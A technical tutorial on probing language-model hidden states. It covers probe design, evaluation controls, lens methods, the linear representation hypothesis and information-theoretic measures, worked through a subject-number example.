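A reasonable position to probe first is the earliest one at which the text determines the property. For facts about a named person or thing, this is the last token of the name, and for what a clause says, it is the punctuation mark that ends the clause. The final token of the text is a better choice if the next token depends on the property, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural. For properties that don't directly determine the next token, the middle layers are a better place to start than the last layer.

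Researchers usually then train a probe at every combination of position and layer, but the best result from such a search is too optimistic. With eight positions and 28 layers, there are 224 probes. If none of the states contained any information and each probe were tested on 1,000 balanced examples, the best would still score around 54% by luck, assuming their errors were independent. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the position and layer on one set of texts and measuring accuracy on another. Neighbouring layers should also give similar results, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an isolated peak at one layer is suspect. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers also suggests that neighbouring layers should give similar results.

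When a probe fails at the last position, the information may not have reached that position by the probed layer, or it may have been useful in a middle layer and become hard to read by the last. It may also have stayed at an earlier position because nothing in the text has required it yet. For example, if a text mentions the Eiffel Tower and then turns to cooking, a probe for "Paris" may fail at the last token even though the model would correctly answer a question about the tower's location if it came next.

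A probe at the last position can fail because the model has not yet moved available information there. A researcher can test for this by adding words that make the property relevant, as Tigges and colleagues did when they ended each film review with "Review Sentiment:". If the probe succeeds only with the added words, the model already had access to the information but had not brought it to the last position without them.

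## How a probe is built, trained and scored

After choosing a position, a researcher needs texts to probe. Testing whether the state just before a verb encodes the subject's number requires sentences where a probe can't succeed by using the last noun alone. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) uses such a dataset, with four conditions. The first letter of each condition's name gives the number of the subject, and the second gives the number of the other noun.

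| Condition | Prefix | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| SS | The key to the cabinet | singular |
| SP | The key to the cabinets | singular |
| PS | The keys to the cabinet | plural |
| PP | The keys to the cabinets | plural |

With the same number of sentences in each condition, a probe that used only the last noun would score 50%. It helps to vary the number of tokens between subject and verb, which Giulianelli and colleagues call the context size, so that the subject is not always the same distance from the last token. Some sentences should also start with an extra word, as in "Usually the keys to the cabinet". Otherwise the subject is always the second word, and a probe could succeed by reading that word's grammatical number.

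The nouns in the test sentences should not occur in training. If "keys" appears in both, the probe can learn to associate traces of that word with the label "plural", and do the same for every other noun, without finding anything that plural subjects have in common. It is safest to divide the nouns before writing the sentences. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical division, with about 64% of the examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeats everything with five random splits.

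The researcher then runs the frozen model once on each prefix and saves the last token's state after every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, so the saved states for 10,000 prefixes take up about 2.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The researcher trains a separate probe on each layer's states.

Some coordinates of a hidden state vary far more than others, so Gao and colleagues first standardise each one:

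$$x_j = \frac{r_j - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

The mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ come from the training examples only. Using the test examples as well would leak information about them into the probe.

### Fitting a linear probe

The most common linear probe is logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad P(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With labels $y_i = +1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular, training looks for the weights $w$ and the threshold term $b$ that minimise

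$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The second part, the L2 penalty, discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

For a calculation by hand, take a state with only two numbers. The first is the output of the attention head from the earlier worked example, which was +0.36 for "The keys to the cabinet". The second marks the last noun as plural (+1) or singular (−1). Leaving out standardisation, the four prefixes have these states:

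| Condition | State |
|---|---|
| SS | (−0.77, −1) |
| SP | (−0.36, +1) |
| PS | (+0.36, −1) |
| PP | (+0.77, +1) |

Suppose training has produced the weights (4, 0.2) and $b = 0.1$. For "The keys to the cabinet",

$$z = 4 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times (-1) + 0.1 = 1.34$$

The probability of "plural" is $1/(1+e^{-1.34}) \approx 0.79$, so the probe predicts "plural", which is correct. This example adds 0.23 to the sum in the loss. If the correct label had been "singular", it would have added 1.57.

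A simpler method averages the states for each label and uses the difference between the averages as the weights. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced it to language-model probing as mass-mean probing. With the threshold halfway between the two averages,

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad b = -\,w \cdot \frac{\mu_{+} + \mu_{-}}{2}$$

In the toy example, the plural states average (0.565, 0) and the singular states (−0.565, 0). The weights are therefore (1.13, 0), so the last noun doesn't affect the score. With only the two attractor conditions, SP and PS, the weights would be (0.72, −2). That probe relies mostly on the last noun differing in number from the subject, so it gets both training sentences right but labels "The keys to the cabinets" singular, with a score of about −1.45. The error comes from the choice of training sentences, so a better fitting method would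 not remove it.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares both methods with a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side.

### Numbers and nonlinear probes

For a property that is itself a number, such as a year or a probability, the usual choice is ridge regression. It minimises the squared error plus an L2 penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(w \cdot x_i + b - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

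If the states and the targets both have mean zero, $b$ is zero and the solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the states. The usual score is $R^2$ on new examples. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also applies the shuffling control from the earlier belief-state experiments, and scores the refitted regression on unshuffled test data, where a high $R^2$ would reveal a fault in the procedure.

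An MLP probe puts a small neural network in place of the weighted sum:

$$z = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c) + b$$

This lets it recover combinations that no linear probe can. In the toy example, a linear probe cannot tell whether the two nouns have the same number. The SS and PP states have the same midpoint, (0, 0), as the SP and PS states, so no straight line can separate the two pairs.

For an input of 4,096 numbers, an MLP probe with 256 hidden units has more than a million parameters, while a linear probe has 4,097. The extra flexibility doesn't always help, judging by a rough comparison in *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which probed OLMo 2 models on factual questions about academic texts from the training data. In the model with 7 billion parameters, the linear probe scored 80.2 out of 100 and the MLP probe 75.7. In the model with 32 billion, the MLP probe did better, scoring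 82.6 to the linear probe's 71.3.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

Imagine labelling 4,000 prefixes by tossing a coin. A linear probe on states of 4,096 numbers could still get every training label right.

To fit $n$ labels, it is enough to solve $n$ equations of the form $w \cdot x_i + b = y_i$. The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so it can solve up to 4,097 such equations, whatever the labels, provided the states are in general position. In two dimensions this means that no three points lie on a line, and a straight line can then separate any three points however one labels them. With four points it can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit is

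$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

In 1965, Thomas Cover derived a formula for the number of ways of labelling a set of points that a linear classifier can fit. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) cites his paper. According to the formula, a linear probe with $d = 4096$ can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 points and exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 points. At 10,000 points, the chance that it can fit random labels perfectly is practically zero.

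Many probing datasets are much smaller than that. Gao and colleagues found that a linear boundary can often separate the labelled states almost perfectly. When the separation is perfect, doubling all the weights always lowers the logistic regression loss, so without a penalty the weights grow without limit. In the calculation above, doubling $z$ from 1.34 to 2.68 cuts that example's loss from 0.23 to 0.07, although the probe's answer stays the same. The L2 penalty keeps the weights finite.

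*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) supplements trained probes with a measure that requires no training. The measure is the smallest number of dimensions a random projection of the states can have while keeping the two classes linearly separable. A lower number means the states separate the classes more clearly.

### Choosing the penalty and the layer

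If the penalty strength $\lambda$ is too small, the probe fits chance patterns in the training sentences. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the difference between the class means of the standardised states, so $\lambda$ controls how far logistic regression departs from the simpler difference-of-means method.

Gao and colleagues fit probes with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the probe with the highest accuracy on the validation examples. They then refit it on the training and validation examples together and measure its accuracy on the test examples. They also use validation accuracy to choose the best layer, so the test examples don't affect the choice of $\lambda$ or layer.

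They tested this procedure on six models and six datasets. At the best layer, the probe with tuned $\lambda$ averaged 86.6% accuracy, 3.1 percentage points above logistic regression with a preset penalty and 4.0 points above the difference of means. xRFM, a more elaborate method, reached 86.4%. The benefit of tuning depended on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all three linear methods scored between 97.9% and 99.8% on the easy Cities dataset. On HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for hate speech, the tuned probe scored 77.0%, the preset one 69.8% and the difference of means 70.7%.

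A researcher who wants to interpret the weights, or add them to a hidden state, also needs a direction that doesn't depend on a few examples. Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time, and measured how similar the resulting directions were (1 means they lie along the same line). The median similarity across models and datasets was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the preset one. The difference of means was more stable on average than either, because averaging reduces the influence of individual examples.

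More training data also helps, and how much is needed depends on the length of the state. The Pythia-410M study of subject number had about 24,000 training sentences for states of 1,024 numbers, far too many for a probe to fit arbitrary labels. The number of test sentences limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points with 200 independent test sentences and 0.3 points with 10,000. Sentences that share nouns are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

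### Scoring the result

The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. In the corpus used by Linzen and colleagues, 68% of subjects are singular, so a probe with 70% accuracy there would be only two percentage points better than always answering "singular". *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which probes for signs that a model is inventing a reference, discards examples until both labels are equally common, lowering the baseline to 50%.

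Belinkov describes lower and upper reference points for a probe's score. For the lower one, researchers can train the same classifier on simpler vectors, such as embeddings that don't depend on context, to see how much the model's processing adds. For the upper one, they can use human performance or a separate model trained directly on the task. Another comparison, selectivity, uses random labels to estimate how much of the probe's score comes from memorisation.

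An average can also hide a systematic failure. With the four-way design, a probe might score 100% on SS and PP but only 60% on SP and PS, where the subject and the last noun differ in number. Its overall accuracy of 80% looks good, but it does only slightly better than guessing on SP and PS.

Accuracy depends on where the probe puts its threshold. AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, does not:

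$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of positive–negative pairs in the right order}}{\text{number of positive–negative pairs}}$$

AUROC is the fraction of plural-singular pairs in which the plural sentence scores higher, with ties counting as half. If two plural sentences score 2.1 and 0.4, and two singular ones score 0.9 and −1.0, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Adding 3 to every score would make a probe with a threshold of zero answer "plural" every time, but the AUROC would still be 0.75. AUROC is therefore useful for testing a probe on a new kind of text, where all the scores may shift together. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* uses it to test whether a probe trained on invented author names also works on titles, venues, years and DOIs. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the direction found for authors carries no information about the other field.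 But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the original threshold still works.

### The logit lens

One readout needs no labels or training. In the blog post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied GPT-2's output step to states from earlier layers, as if each were the last:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(r_t^{\ell})\right)$$

Each row of $W_U$ is the output vector for one token. After the prefix "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in the earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. In most of the examples, the model's final answer was already among the top candidates by the middle layers.

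For subject number, one can compare the scores of "are" and "is":

$$z = (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(r_t^{\ell})$$

Apart from the normalisation, the logit lens is a linear probe that uses the model's own weights. It can't overfit because none of its weights are fitted to the probing data. But it suits only properties that correspond to particular tokens, and the post warns that the state may contain other information that the lens misses.

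The method also assumes that early layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one, which isn't true of every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess was often the current input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the comparison differed by only 0.0068 bits.

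The tuned lens converts the state $r$ at layer $\ell$ with a learned matrix and offset, $A_\ell r + b_\ell$, and then applies the output step. Training adjusts the matrix and offset to make the resulting predictions match the model's own final probabilities, so it needs no labels. In every model family tested, these predictions were much closer to the model's final ones than those made by applying the output step directly.

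Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), also corrects for changing coordinates. Its matrix is the average effect of a small change in the state on the last layer's states at the same and later positions, measured over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r_{t'}^{L}}{\partial r_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

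The Jacobian lens is meant to detect words the model may produce later as well as the next token. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Outside tests have given mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the correct answer ranked lower with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens in all 11 GPT-2 layers tested. That test averaged over at most 150 sequences, but increasing the number from 30 made little difference.

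### Why linear readouts often work

A transformer is highly nonlinear, so it may seem odd that weighted sums recover so much from its states. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that parts of the model also read the states through linear maps. An attention head multiplies each state by a value matrix and an output matrix before adding the result elsewhere, and the output step multiplies the last state by $W_U$. (They leave out layer normalisation.)

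Their argument assumes that layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream and that the same weights apply at every position. They call a feature communicable if it occurs in several contexts and one of these linear maps can recover it. For such a feature there is a vector $w_f$ for which $w_f \cdot r$ depends only on the feature's value. If two contexts $c$ and $c'$ share that value, then

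$$w_f \cdot \left(r(c) - r(c')\right) = 0$$

The two states must have the same component along $w_f$, though they can differ in any direction at right angles to it. A probe that learns $w_f$ therefore works in every context.

The argument is weaker than it may sound, because the definition of "communicable" already requires the feature to be linearly recoverable. The argument explains why one direction can work across many contexts, but it doesn't show that any particular property must be linear. A model can also use information nonlinearly, through its MLPs or the match between queries and keys. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge the exception for queries and keys.

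Their experiment supports the idea that the output step shapes the hidden states. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output step. The MLP gave the right answer about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same states was right only about 20% of the time. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. So a model with a nonlinear output step can learn states that linear probes can't read, but it doesn't always do so.

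Other researchers have tried to explain linear structure by how models are trained. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Jiang and colleagues that next-token training promotes linear structure in the last layer. Linear probes usually work best in the middle layers, where the proof doesn't apply, and the survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

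### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks represent features as directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues take two versions of it from Smith (2024):

- Strong: a network represents all the features it uses as linear directions.
- Weak: it represents some of them that way.

A single counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can reply that any counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one claim at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and set of texts $D$. The feature $f$ is linearly represented if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

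$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{loss}\left(W r(x) + b,\; f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

for an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which requires an intervention.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known counterexample to the strong version in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle needs two dimensions, and no rotation splits it into two independent features. Engels and colleagues still regard it as linear in a broader sense, because it lies in a plane.

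Whether a linear probe succeeds on such a circle depends on what it has to predict. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a straight line can cut off any one of them, so a linear probe can separate Monday from the other days perfectly. But if a linear regression has to predict the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, its $R^2$ can't exceed 0.66, because Sunday lies next to Monday on the circle. If the targets are instead $\cos(2\pi k/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/7)$ for day $k$, the regression can fit both exactly.

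More recent work suggests that the model uses only seven points on the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The states for thousands of web page excerpts also clustered around the seven days. A smooth curve through the clusters would therefore imply intermediate values that the model doesn't seem to represent.

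Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Kantamneni and Tegmark found spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. When a spiral climbs along a straight axis, linear regression can recover a number's size from its position along that axis, while the turns encode a repeating pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs, a type of recurrent network, can encode a token's position in concentric layers, where the information lies in the distance from the centre rather than in any single direction.

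### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe linear probes on a model trained on games of Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Converting one property into the other requires combining it with whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't compute that combination, just as it can't compute whether two nouns have the same number.

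A linear readout may fail to recover a fact even when the model has learned it well. Merullo and colleagues found linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B from countries to their capitals, which often appear together in training texts, but none that worked for rarer pairings such as companies and their CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast, even though the models had learned both relations well.

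When a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a curved form or as a combination of other features. The probe may also have had too few examples or too strong a penalty. More data, a different definition of the property or an MLP probe can help tell these cases apart. If only the MLP succeeds, the researcher still has to check whether it recovered the property from the state or computed it from simpler information there.

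## Does the probe read the state or learn the task itself?

Linear probes, like MLP probes, can work out a property from simpler information in the state. Suppose the task is to predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state. The state at "cabinet" identifies the word, so a probe trained on "cabinet" with the label "noun" can learn to associate the two. It would then label "cabinet" correctly even if nothing in the state marked nouns as a group, and its accuracy would reflect its own training more than the model's.

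### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that runs LSTMs over a sentence in both directions, on news text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their control task keeps the states but replaces the tags:

1. For each distinct word, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Cabinet" might become a past-tense verb.
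2. Give the word this tag wherever it occurs, in the training and the test sentences.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the new tags and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
4. Subtract the result from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word from its state and memorise its tag. Each word must keep the same tag throughout, because if every occurrence had its own random tag, memorised tags would be useless on new sentences and the control task would only measure guessing.

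| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, through a bottleneck of 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the ordinary linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra flexibility mostly helps it memorise. Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

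Selectivity does not show how much of the 97.2% came from memorisation, because a probe that could have memorised the tags may still have relied on something more general. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the MLP was more accurate than the simpler probe (92.3% against 89.0%) but less selective (−0.7 against 6.6). Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the MLP for this task, because a simpler probe may not be able to extract some information about sentence structure.

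A control task for subject number could give each subject noun a random label, so that "keys" always counts as "A" and "dogs" as "B". No probe can beat guessing on this task if the training and test sets use different nouns, so the control task is most useful when the sets share their vocabulary.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks, and researchers have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed. Copies from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each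 position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the part-of-speech control task because a lookup table with no learned weights solves it as well as anything can. The table repeats the training tag for each known word and gives new words the most common tag. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorise poorly, even though knowing a language also involves memorising a great deal.

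*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that obtains labels by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A state that makes words easy to identify also makes random tags easier to learn, which undermines the control task's assumption that accuracy on them comes from the probe alone.

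### Untrained models and word embeddings

A researcher can also keep the probe and labels the same and change the model. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares trained LSTMs with an untrained one with random weights. On part-of-speech tags, an MLP probe on the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the same kind of probe on the best language model. On a set of 1,327 more detailed grammatical labels, it was 8 points behind.

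An untrained network has learned nothing about grammar, but it still mixes each word with its neighbours, and different combinations of words usually produce different states. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe memorised the labels of these combinations. Two results support this. Probes trained to identify a neighbouring word from a state did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. And when they trained the grammar probes on 1% of the labelled sentences, leaving little to memorise, the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most common label. The best language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the detailed labels.

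Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy could hide the effect of training. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received the same word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained LSTM. Words were harder to identify from ELMo's states, yet the probe was about as accurate, so it probably relied more on features that ELMo had learned.

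The same comparison makes sense for transformers. The injectivity theorem covers random weights too, so a probe with enough capacity and data could learn subject number even from an untrained transformer.

Comparing a probe on hidden states with a probe on word embeddings shows how much information the context adds. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, and measured how many bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained. In English, the uncertainty started at 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39 and a probe on BERT to 0.23, so context removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Parts of speech are therefore a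 poor test of whether a state contains information about the rest of the sentence.

Suppose a probe predicts subject number from the state at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". The embedding of "cabinet" alone is too weak a baseline because it contains no information about "keys". The average embedding of the whole prefix is fairer. If a probe does equally well on that average, the state at "cabinet" may only record which words came before it.

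### The text already contains the information

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection. Let $S$ be the text, $R$ the hidden state and $T$ the property. The information that the state provides about the property is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who has the state. The model computes the state from the text, so by the data processing inequality the state cannot provide more information about the property than the text does. If different texts always give different states, the ideal observer can also work out the text from the state. Then

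$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$$

and the two amounts are equal. In 2020 this uniqueness was an assumption, which the later theorem supports for final-token states in GPT-type models.

A real probe only gives a lower limit on this information. If it leaves an average uncertainty of $H_q(T \mid R)$ on new examples, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe brings the limit closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most powerful probe available, which is the opposite of the usual advice. They also reject the distinction between a state that encodes the property and a probe that learns the task, because with an ideal probe there would be no difference.

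In exact arithmetic, the state at "cabinet" determines whether "keys" is singular or plural in almost any model with attention, even an untrained one. The amount of information in the state is therefore uninteresting, because an ideal probe would reveal facts about English and none about the model.

The experiments show that real probes partly measure how easily a learner can extract information from the hidden states. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, while the probe on fastText left only 0.23. In theory, BERT's states cannot contain less information than fastText vectors, since one can recover the word from the states and look up its fastText vector. The probe on BERT did worse because it had to learn from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define ease of extraction precisely.

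### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use the length of a message to measure how easily a probe can predict labels from hidden states. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the right label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.95 takes about 0.07 bits.

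Bob needs the probe too. In the online code, he trains it himself as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both then train identical probes on those labels, Alice uses hers to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything so far. With $K$ possible labels, $n_1$ labels in the first block and $B$ blocks in all, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} C_b, \qquad C_b = \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} -\log_2 P_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

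where $C_b$ is the cost of block $b$ and $P_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before it.

Suppose we have 800 prefixes, each labelled "singular" or "plural", and their states in two models, A and B. For simplicity, we assume that the probe gives every correct label within a block the same probability.

| Labels | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
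| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.65 | 124 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 192 | | 439 |

After training on all 800 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate on new sentences. But encoding the labels takes less than half as many bits with A's states, because the probe learns the pattern from fewer examples.

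Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the weights directly. Its length is

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[C(w)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over possible weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is a narrower one that Alice chooses after seeing the labels. The first term measures how far $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$, and is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. $C(w)$ is the number of bits needed to send all the labels using a probe with weights $w$. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, so minimising the total removes unnecessary units.

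They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with an MLP probe. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, it scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, or about 0.1 and 0.55 bits per word. (Without compression, each tag takes 5.5 bits, because there are 45 possible tags.) The variational code gave similar totals and also showed that the probe for real tags needed fewer units. That probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

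On ELMo's word vectors, before any LSTM layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). Description length was longer for random tags (302 kilobits) than for real ones (173 kilobits), as expected. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for random tags in eight, but description length was longer for them in all ten.

The length of the online code also separates trained from untrained models. On a larger set of part-of-speech data, the code needed 462 kilobits with word vectors, 294 with the first layer of an untrained network and 192 with that of the trained one. The untrained network helps because its first layer combines each word with its neighbours. It helped much less when the task was to label phrases, such as noun phrases. The totals there, in the same order, were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits, so most of the improvement came from training.

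Earlier researchers had exposed the same differences by shrinking the probe or its training set, but they had to choose the sizes by hand. Description length accounts for both probe size and training data in one number. It still depends on the size of the dataset, because the bits needed to learn a pattern make up a smaller share of the total when there are more labels to send, so only totals for the same labels are comparable.

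### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. In principle an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original, but someone who can't decrypt it learns nothing. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is that of the best reader in the family:

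$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best reader that does not see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the family includes every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For linear regression under simple assumptions, it is $R^2$ times the variance of the target, so $R^2$, a familiar probing score, already measures usable information.

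The four prefixes that combine "key" or "keys" with "cabinet" or "cabinets" are a small example. Let $Y$ be whether the two nouns are both singular or both plural, rather than one of each. If all four prefixes are equally common, a reader without the state has one bit of uncertainty about $Y$.

| State at the last noun | Usable by linear probes | Usable by MLP probes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the last noun only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
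| Numbers of both nouns, in separate coordinates | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, plus a coordinate for whether they match | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the middle row, the best linear probe ignores the state and gives each answer a probability of 50%. If a later layer compares the two numbers and writes the result to a new coordinate, the information usable by linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the earlier state already contained everything needed for the answer. Such processing can increase usable information but not ordinary information. Usable information also rose in the image model, whose later layers were easier for linear probes to read.

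When a linear probe fails to extract everything, the result then shows how much linear readers can extract and is not just a poor estimate of the total. The researcher still has to choose a family of readers and state it. Linear readers are a reasonable choice for a transformer, since parts of the model also read states linearly. Small families also have a practical advantage, because the limits Xu and colleagues prove on the error of finite-sample estimates are tighter for simpler families.

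At the other extreme, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) defines the family with a whole language model, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This kind of reader brings a great deal of its own knowledge to the task.

### Reconstructing the state from known features

None of these measures separates properties that usually occur together. A probe for parts of speech may succeed because the state identifies the word, and many words are almost always nouns or almost always verbs. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe takes known features of a word and predicts the model's hidden state with ridge regression. Its score is the share of the variation in the states that it fails to explain:

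$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

They fit the regression with all features, then remove one group and refit it. The increase in UV measures what that group contributes beyond the others. If part of speech contributed nothing beyond the word's identity, removing it would not increase UV.

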